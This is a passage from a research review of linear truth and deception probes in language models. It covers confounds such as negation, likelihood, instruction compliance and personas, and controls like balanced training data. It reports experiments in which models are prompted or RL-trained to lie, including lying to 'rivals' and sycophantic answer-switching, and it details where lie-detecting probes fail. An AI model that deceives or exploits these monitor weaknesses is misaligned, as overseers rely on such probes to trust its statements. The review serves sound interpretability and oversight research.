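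Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% and G for about 10%. Since variance grows with the square of strength, P was about twice as strong as G, as in the first row of the table. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, G explained more and P was weakening. Bürger and colleagues had also found two directions at layer 12, in a closely related model of the same size. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is only a passing stage in the model's processing.

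Bao and colleagues probed each model at one layer. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12 or 13, near the point where G and P are equally strong. Probes a few layers later might have generalised on all six topics. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from how far the transition had progressed at the chosen layer, rather than from capability.

Layer choice does not explain the LLaMA 30B results as easily, because the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann tested were all near the end of the model, well past the depth at which the problem disappeared in the newer model. Perhaps the older model never fully separated truth from polarity, or perhaps its last layers mainly carry information about the next word, which Azaria and Mitchell gave as a reason to try earlier layers. Probing all 60 layers of LLaMA 30B with balanced data would help distinguish these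 explanations.

Negation is no longer a serious obstacle to truth probes on short factual sentences in recent models, provided researchers include enough negated sentences in training, read the activations at a later layer, or do both. But the evidence that later layers help comes from sentences about where cities are and from models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. These studies also negated simple sentences by inserting "not" or "doesn't". They did not test whether the same probes can handle a denial that is spread over several sentences or only implied.

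## Do truth probes track what the model is likely or instructed to say?

Adding negated sentences to the training data breaks the link between truth and matching names. But a true answer also tends to be the one the model is most likely to give and the one it is instructed to give. On many datasets, a probe could succeed by detecting either of these properties instead of truth.

### Why true sentences tend to be likely

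A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many more people have written that Paris is in France than that Paris is in Japan, so a model trained on their text gives the true sentence a higher probability. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for sentences about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is still a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in".

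Keeping track of truth can also help a model predict text, as the section on negation explained. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They trained small networks on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The networks first memorised individual facts and later developed a direction that separated true from false, which improved their predictions of the second fact. However, the "true" fact about each subject was the one that appeared most often in training, so the truth direction in these networks also separates common statements from uncommon ones.

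Developers then train chat models to give honest answers, which strengthens the link between truth and likelihood.

### A probe trained on likely text

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes only detect likely text. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages that ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages weren't factual statements, so a probe trained to tell the two endings apart could learn likelihood but not truth. Such probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones.

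Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so the activations must carry some information about truth beyond likelihood. But any truth probe could still rely partly on likelihood. The unlikely text used in the control was also crude. One passage about installing software ends "I have installed python 3.7 together", which is odd English, whereas a false answer to a question can be fluent. A probe trained on these endings may detect awkward wording more than unlikely answers.

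Likelihood also affects how clearly the activations separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the wording of true and false statements less familiar by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the tokens lower probabilities. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, and the score fell as perplexity rose. Scores fell in the same way in three other model families. Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on the altered text, so the drop reflects true and false statements becoming harder to separate in the activations, not just probes failing to transfer to new wording. However, some of the typos may have made the statements harder to understand.

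### True and false answers under the same persona

Von Klinski and colleagues tested these confounds in a setting relevant to lie detection. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the relevant facts, which gave 8,916 responses. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The system prompt described the character but did not dictate the answers. For example, when told only "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", Llama answered that the government had faked the Moon landing.

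They count a response as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the model consistently asserts as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. This definition doesn't settle whose belief a probe ought to measure. Here, the default belief always agreed with the facts because they discarded questions that the assistant got wrong.

In this version of the test, a probe can identify every lie from the system prompt alone. It can also use likelihood, because the true answer was more likely than the false one in 83% of pairs, averaged across the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version by prefilling, which means they placed each answer after the character's prompt as if the model had given it while playing the character. The true and false answers about the Moon landing now both come after the instruction to be a conspiracy theorist, so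 a probe can no longer use the prompt to distinguish them.

The shared prompt removes one confound but reverses two others. When a model plays a conspiracy theorist, the true answer is less likely than the false one and goes against the instruction. Several probes that had done well now ranked most false answers above the true ones. One of them, trained on replies to the question "Did you lie?", had its AUROC on Llama fall from 0.901 to 0.328.

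On average, the probes did worse when the true answer was the unnatural one, meaning the one the model would not have produced itself, than when the false answer was. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt instead of the character's, which makes the false answer the unnatural one. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, and the average over all the probes was 0.798, compared with 0.676 under the character's prompt. Unnatural text alone therefore can't explain the drop, because one of the two answers is unnatural under either prompt.

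In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-play had only a small effect on truth-probe scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, then tested it on false statements that each figure would have believed. On average, role-play moved the scores of these statements only 5% of the way from the typical score of a false statement to that of a true one. They placed the statements in the user's message, and von Klinski and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear whether the model would make them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's own reply, but they accept that their probes may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

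### Setting truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues built three reversed tests to find out what information the probes were using. This is similar to testing an orientation decoder on a different frame.

| Test | Prompt | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz has been giving points for false answers and now asks whether 11 is prime | Yes | No |
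| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so | 42 | 13 |
| Compliance | The model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

The quiz gives the model 16 earlier rounds with nearly all the answers false, which makes another false answer more likely. Von Klinski and colleagues confirmed that the false answer was more likely in every pair. Nora's prompt explicitly allows the model to disagree with her, so both answers comply with it. The compliance test is the brackets test from the first section. It also includes prompts that ask for round brackets, so a probe cannot succeed just by scoring one shape higher.

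They tried nine earlier probes, counting two versions of the same truth probe separately. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of these and for a new probe they trained to avoid the confounds.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
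| The same facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

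Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The exception was the probe based on the question "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956. Its developers had reversed its direction because of their own test results, and it was also the wrong way round on most of the persona answers. Reversing a probe changes a score of s to 1 − s, so without the reversal it would have scored 0.044, much like the others.

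In the likelihood test, the quiz states the correct answer as a "factual assessment" before each reply, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting whether the reply matches that answer. A high score therefore shows that the probe doesn't simply follow likelihood, but not that it can recognise truth when the prompt doesn't state the correct answer.

### What a score near zero reveals

A variation on the earlier two-feature example shows why scores near 0 are more informative than scores of 0.5. Let T be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let C be +1 for an answer that obeys the instruction and −1 for one that doesn't. If a and c measure how strongly the probe responds to each, then

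score = aT + cC + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the reversed test C is always −T, so the score becomes (a − c)T + noise and the AUROC depends only on the difference between a and c.

| Response to truth (a) | Response to compliance (c) | AUROC when T and C agree | AUROC in the reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
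| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.92 |

A score of 0.5 could come from a probe that detects nothing, perhaps because the format is unfamiliar, or from one that responds equally to truth and compliance. A score of 0.03 rules out both explanations. A high score is also ambiguous, since the last row shows that a probe can reach 0.92 even if compliance influences it half as much as truth does.

A score near zero doesn't by itself show what the probe tracks instead of truth. In the brackets test, "[11]" follows the instruction, but it is probably also more likely than "(13)", because the model gives a high probability to starting with a square bracket. The probe trained on statements in a chat scored 1.000 on the likelihood test and 0.105 on the compliance test, so a general tendency to favor likely answers can't explain the low compliance score. Compliance, or something specific to obeying a format, is a better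 explanation.

### How instructions get into a truth probe

For some probes, the training data make this failure easy to understand. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained on the same fact after an instruction to pretend to be honest and after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. Both replies begin with the same words, such as "The blue whale is the". The training data leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the truth of the reply. The only systematic difference between the two classes is therefore the instruction.

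Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes for Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. That is possible, but the same training would also produce a probe that detects the wording of the instruction or the role it assigns, whether or not the model goes on to lie.

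The standard probe scored only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about things they know. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697, but it was chosen for its score on that same dataset, so this figure is probably too high. Probes trained and tested within a single dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore usually contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies, but training with the standard instructions did not produce a probe that used it.

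Deceptive instructions can't be the whole explanation. The chat version of the truth probe learned from examples in which the user asks the model to state a fact. A false statement disobeys that request, so truth and compliance still coincided. But the original version learned from bare statements with no instruction, and it scored 0.070 on the compliance test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the models' own training may be the cause. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a false statement breaks a rule, and the activations may represent falsehood and disobedience in similar ways. The researchers did not test this directly, but one could compare each chat model with the version that existed before this training.

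Even instructions that don't ask for deception can affect a truth probe. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction and can help that direction generalise to other factual tasks. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that the sentences before a statement often change a probe's output, even when they should be irrelevant to whether the statement is true.

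### Training with answers that disobey

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on the same kind of true and false statements, with and without "not", as the chat version of the truth probe, and added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In one example, the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O after a system prompt to answer "No" to every question. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as replies, with "Yes" labelled as honest. The models gave the obedient but false answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two replies, so a probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would get these examples wrong.

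With these examples, the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.976 on the shared-prompt test. Changing which token the probe uses had already helped with the personas. The original truth probe used the activation at the last token of a statement and scored 0.607 on the shared-prompt test. Switching to the special token that marks the end of a reply, which is the same in every example, raised this to 0.898.

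As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, the perfect scores on the three reversed tests are not surprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from these confounds. The data did not include private beliefs like Nora's, but three of the earlier probes also scored 1.000 on the test of those beliefs. The shared-prompt result is more informative because the training data contained no personas. But that test also sets truth against likelihood and compliance, so it partly tests the same separation the probe was trained to make.

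On the shared-prompt test, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. It did worst on fictional worlds, scoring only 0.693 for a British wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-known fictional worlds may be closely entangled with facts about the real one.

The results for the earlier probes varied much more between models. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on the compliance test with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. The almost universal failure on this test with Llama 3.3 70B therefore doesn't generalize to all models, and the same training data can produce probes that detect different things in different models.

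Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee success with personas either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but only 0.171 on the shared-prompt test. Some other confound must be involved, possibly that the follow-up question picks up the character's point of view. A model playing a flat-earther might treat "the Earth is round" as a lie when asked about it. Nora's test might not reveal this, because her prompt describes a belief without asking the model to argue for it.

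### When the model misjudges its own answer

A probe meant to detect correct answers could also be detecting whether the model thinks its answer is correct. Correctness and the model's judgement usually agree, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, such as 197 for 14 × 14. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors. For each question, Lu selected one correct and one incorrect answer and asked the same model whether it believed each was correct.

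Lu built a probe from the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, recorded before the model was asked for its judgement. When Lu trained the probe on maths and tested it on films, or the other way round, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected. This happened in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs for this wrong ordering between 0.567 and 0.874.

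Lu estimated separate directions for correctness and for the model's judgement. The judgement direction transferred better even after adjusting for the length and likelihood of the answers, so likelihood does not seem to explain the difference. However, Lu included only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only confident judgements, so the study doesn't show how often a correctness probe would give misleading results in ordinary use.

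This would be a serious problem for a probe meant to catch a model's mistakes, but much less of a problem for a lie detector, which shouldn't flag honest mistakes.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Several studies have reported that truth or deception probes score below chance when a model is under pressure to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels can produce this result even when the truth is still easy to decode, so below-chance scores don't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

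Jayabahu used a game in which the system prompt tells the model that a flag is set to 0 or 1, and the user asks for its value. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

| User | Flag | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. As in the two-feature example, training on either label produces the same probe. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

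Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. Each prompt assigned two new letters to the values 0 and 1 so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the output symbol. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 on conversations with rivals across three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

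The comparison shows that the flag was still linearly decodable when the first probe appeared to find the opposite. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, some of them from rivals. The remedy resembles those for negation and for von Klinski and colleagues' probe, since each adds examples where the confound and truth differ.

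The labels alone don't determine what a probe will learn. Two other models that Jayabahu trained gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag's value. On these models, probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth, although the labels were just as ambiguous. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes trained separately for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, but a single probe trained on a reference wording scored at least 0.875 on all of them. For one wording, the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

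Jayabahu did not reproduce the earlier failures, such as the 0.374 on MASK, so perfect aliasing is only a possible explanation for them. The game is also much simpler than ordinary deception. Its prompt states the value of the flag, and the probe may have been reading a copy that the network carried forward. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both allies and rivals was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it was reading the result of the comparison. But Jayabahu could not train any model to deceive reliably in this version. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have for a model that has never been caught lying.

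## How far does a truth direction depend on its training data?

Researchers can add training data to remove a confound once they know about it, as they did for negation and instructions. But Levinstein and Herrmann argue that some confounds will survive any choice of labelled data. A supervised probe learns to predict the labels, and people can label only sentences whose truth they can settle. That excludes sentences such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices".

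### Properties that fit the labels as well as truth

In a dataset of settled facts, many properties coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that detected any of these would also do well on held-out data. It could even score higher than a probe that detected truth if some labels were wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but isn't clearly true.

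Better data can rule out some of these properties. Including common misconceptions separates truth from common belief, and including little-known facts separates "true" from "true and commonly believed". But no labelled sentence can separate "true" from "true and verifiable", because nobody would know how to label a true sentence that nobody can verify. This is a problem because Levinstein and Herrmann ultimately want to use probes on sentences whose truth we don't know. Their argument doesn't show that a probe is likely to learn such a property, and a model may have no direction for "true and verifiable" at all.

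### Why logical coherence doesn't single out truth

Unsupervised probes such as contrast-consistent search (CCS) rely on logical coherence instead of labels. But Levinstein and Herrmann prove that truth isn't the only property for which the outputs for a statement and its negation can add up to 1. For any proposition A, the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. Let A be "x is true and has property P", where P could be that most people believe x. "Not A" then means "x is false or lacks P", so

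Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1

If the first probability is 0.7, the second is 0.3, whatever P is. The same reasoning works for "x or P".

The proof requires the probe to treat the two sentences in a pair differently. If it detected "true and commonly believed" in both, it would return 0 for both a little-known fact and its negation, which breaks the rule that the two outputs sum to 1. Coherence therefore excludes some alternatives, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept, but it doesn't exclude "most people believe this", at least on questions where most people have a view.

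Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If h is 1 when the question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, the probe returns h for one member of the contrast pair and 1 − h for the other. Its loss is minimal because its outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them.

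### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues inserted distracting features into the text to see what training finds in practice. Their main results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They made a contrast pair from each film review by adding a claim that its sentiment was positive in one version and negative in the other. They trained CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, 50 times each. With ordinary prompts, all three methods could usually classify the sentiment.

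The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The two simpler methods now sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

In another experiment, each prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the claim, which is a simpler explanation than that they had found a character's belief.

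A third experiment avoids that problem because Alice gives no opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her choosing the topics of several example texts. She answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, while doing well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic. This is better evidence that a probe can follow a character's view, although the result depended on the method and on the random starting point.

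Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. The random words and opinions were unrelated to the labels, so supervised training could ignore them. Correct labels don't help a probe separate truth from the properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, because those properties coincide with the labels.

### Training on many datasets at once

After their TruthfulQA probe failed on other datasets, Liu and colleagues tried to make probes less dependent on dataset-specific features by training new ones on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. They tested these on eight datasets from three other kinds of task (answering questions from memory, summarising and completing a text). The table compares their difference-in-means probe with asking the model whether an answer is correct and with using the probability the model assigns to the answer.

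| Model | Probe | Asking the model | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 70.5% | 64.8% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 73.9% | 72.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 59.1% | 64.3% |

Adding more kinds of task generally improved the results, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Liu and colleagues see this as support for a universal "truthfulness hyperplane", a boundary that separates correct from incorrect answers in activation space. The probes also beat the model's answer probabilities by 8 to 13 points, so likelihood alone can't easily explain their success.

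The probes still benefited from features of particular datasets. When the training data included examples from the test datasets, the average accuracy of logistic regression on LLaMA2-7B-chat rose from 69% to 79%. On XSum, a set of news summaries, it rose from 64% to 90%. Language models wrote many of the false answers in the collection, so a probe could have learned to recognise their style.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

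A probe with only the labels "true" and "false" has no label for statements about things the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added a third class. They built datasets about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each contained true statements, false statements and statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

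Existing probes, including difference-in-means and TTPD, often labelled invented statements true or false with confidence, even with an added option to abstain when the evidence for "true" or "false" was unclear. They also transferred poorly from one dataset to another.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe that examines every token instead of only the last one. For each class, it finds the tokens that best distinguish that class from the others, keeps those in the part of the sentence that completes the claim (such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"), and trains a linear classifier on them. It then combines the three classifiers' scores into probabilities. This probe transferred best between datasets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false, and that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of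 a single axis.

The better transfer is useful, but both conclusions depend on the invented names. The third signal could be unfamiliarity, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that researchers still need to check how well invented statements represent real gaps in knowledge. The comparison also favours their probe, because the older probes were not trained on any examples of the third class.

The third class can also make the directions for truth and falsehood look less opposed than they are. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −2), with equal numbers of each. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites. But the difference between the true statements and the average of the other two classes is (1.5, 1), and the same calculation for the false statements gives (−1.5, 1). These directions have a cosine similarity of −0.38, compared with −1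 for exact opposites. A cosine above −1 is therefore only weak evidence that a model represents truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares different kinds of truth. Its datasets cover definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical behaviour ("I told the jury the correct information"). The main experiments used logistic regression on activations from layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B.

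The study also included two unusual kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user with relevant expertise had suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model changed its answer to match the user's. Some of these changes may not have been lies, because the user may have persuaded the model. For "expectation-inverted" lying, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers then labelled true statements as lies because they went against the request.

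Within each dataset, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also did well on the other four, but scored about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

Because the labels are inverted, these scores are hard to interpret as simple failures. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that followed only literal truth would score 0, and one that followed only compliance with the request would score 1, so a score near 0.5 is as ambiguous as in the brackets test. The score of 0.28 in the other direction suggests that literal truth influenced the probe somewhat, with its sign reversed.

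A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. The study presents this as evidence for a general truth direction. But "honest" meant true in most of the data and false in the expectation-inverted set, so the combined probe cannot be reading literal truth alone. It may detect whether a statement is what the situation calls for, which is close to the compliance that confounded earlier probes.

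The researchers also looked for directions specific to one dataset. They found a direction that worked across all the datasets, removed it from the activations, trained again and repeated this several times. They then removed directions shared by only some of the datasets. A probe trained on what remained could still classify its own dataset but scored close to chance on the others. In a separate experiment, after the researchers removed the information that predicted one kind of truth, probes transferred to some of the other kinds but not all. They conclude that a model has truth directions ranging from general to highly specific.

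Chat training seems to affect how much these directions overlap. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70B base model, but 0.62 in the chat version. A shortcut that depended only on the text should work about equally well in both, so the drop probably reflects a change in the model.

In the same study, the similarity between two probes' directions, weighted by how much the test data vary along each, also predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). This explains less than it may seem to, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, any probe whose scores agree with it must also do well.

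### Probes that react to sarcasm and rehearsed lines

A lie detector should ignore false statements that aren't meant to deceive anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B do so. One was trained on replies given after honest and deceptive instructions, the method Natarajan and colleagues studied, and the other on role-play in which characters had a reason to lie.

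Every reply in the new tests was honest in context. In one, the user asked for sarcasm, and the model called the Mona Lisa a "completely-underappreciated" masterpiece. In another, the model played an actor rehearsing a line about a grandmother's urgent surgery. The table shows the share of replies that the probes wrongly flagged as deceptive.

| Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactual answers or reciting a line | 87–100% |
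| Paraphrasing or translating someone else's lie, or speaking as an alien | below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant, probe trained on role-play | 96% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant, probe trained on instructions | 4% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes do not detect an intention to deceive. The actor, the paraphraser and the translator all repeat a deceptive message, yet the probes flagged the actor far more often, so they must have responded to something besides the message. The peasant test shows most directly how much training data matter, because the two probes gave nearly opposite results in the same model.

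These rates depend on the threshold for flagging a reply, so a probe might still rank real lies above rehearsed ones. Sarcastic replies and deliberate wrong answers are also literally false, so a truth probe should flag them. The results are stronger evidence against using these probes as lie detectors than against the idea that they respond to falsehood.

Natarajan and colleagues found similar errors in ordinary use. Their standard probe flagged many harmless examples of fiction writing. It also sometimes flagged truthful replies when the model played a company spokesperson whose role called for a lie. They suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when lying would be appropriate.

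*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. In one test, the researchers ask a multiple-choice question ten times and keep it only if the model always gives the same answer. They then add a hint that pressures the model to switch, and exclude responses that mention the answer key. The paper concludes that probes can detect deception that a model does not put into words. A probe can't pass this test by recognising sarcasm or a stage rehearsal. But as with the sycophancy data, a model that switches may have changed its judgement rather than lied.

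### Separate shortcuts or shared directions?

There are two ways to explain why probes transfer to some datasets and not others. Each dataset may have its own shortcut, with no truth direction in common, or a model may have a general truth direction alongside more specific ones. A small calculation shows which results can distinguish these cases. Suppose each dataset has its own feature, which averages +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones in that dataset and is uninformative in all others. In the second case, there is also a shared feature that averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. All features have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the AUROC of a difference-in-means probe.

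| Training datasets | Shortcuts only, datasets in training | Shortcuts only, new dataset | With shared feature, datasets in training | With shared feature, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

A probe trained jointly on several datasets can do well on all of them even if they have nothing in common, because it can add their shortcuts together. So the success of the combined probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is weak evidence for a shared direction. Transfer to new datasets is much better evidence. In the example, transfer improves with the number of training datasets because the shortcuts average out, and Liu and colleagues found the same improvement. But a confound shared across the datasets would also produce it, so transfer alone can't show that the common feature is truth.

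Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether wording could be the shared feature. He trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model's activations. These classifiers were near chance on most datasets but reached 97% to 99% on number comparisons, so the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on those comparisons is little evidence that it detects anything beyond the text. But a classifier trained on number comparisons was only 49% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the original probes had reached 97%. When trained on affirmative and negated sentences about cities and tested on negated statements about translations, the classifier scored 50% and the probes 96% to 99%.

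Likelihood can't easily explain that last result either, because true negated translations tend to be less likely than false ones. Poulis and colleagues found transfer between even less similar kinds of text. They trained a probe at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", and it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of statements about cities, including a negated set. Equations and sentences about cities share almost no wording, so this is some of the strongest evidence for a shared direction. The shared property could still be something merely close to truth, such as agreement with what most sources state, as we would expect from Levinstein and Herrmann's argument.

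The same study found cases where transfer fails. One set of statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the statements were true, but along a different direction. For arithmetic with three operations, true and false statements were hard to separate in the activations, perhaps because the model had not computed the answer.

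For short statements that a model can check easily, the evidence favours a shared direction over separate shortcuts. For lying, role-play and harder reasoning, probes still depend heavily on their training data. It is unclear whether the more specific directions represent different kinds of truth or only features of the datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used a language model to write most of its statements about truth, and acknowledges that this may have introduced spurious features. Researchers could test this by building two datasets about the same kind of truth from different sources. A direction that represents fictional truth, for example, should work on both, while a shortcut created by the way one dataset was written should not.

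## Which controls catch a confound, and what do they cost?

The most reliable remedy for a known confound is to collect data in which it no longer correlates with the target. Researchers have done this for truth probes by adding negated sentences or answers that conflict with an instruction. Often that isn't possible, because the confound is a property of the participants or because nobody has noticed it yet. Neuroscientists and language-model researchers have developed several other controls for these cases, but some of them introduce new errors.

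### Balancing the training data

In the two-feature example from the first section, feature 1 weakly encodes the target T and feature 2 strongly encodes the confound C. A decoder trained on data in which T and C always agree relies almost entirely on feature 2.

Suppose the researcher rebuilds the training data so that C agrees with T in half the cases. Feature 1 is unchanged, but feature 2 now averages zero for both classes, because C is +1 as often as −1 in each. The difference between the class averages is (1, 0), so all the weight goes to feature 1. The repaired decoder is 69% accurate on test data whether C agrees with T, is independent of it or is reversed.

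The repair lowers the decoder's accuracy from 98% to 69% on held-out data like the original. A researcher who checked only this accuracy would conclude that the repair had made the decoder worse.

A few counterexamples are not enough. The table shows how the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis varies with the share of training data in which C disagrees with T.

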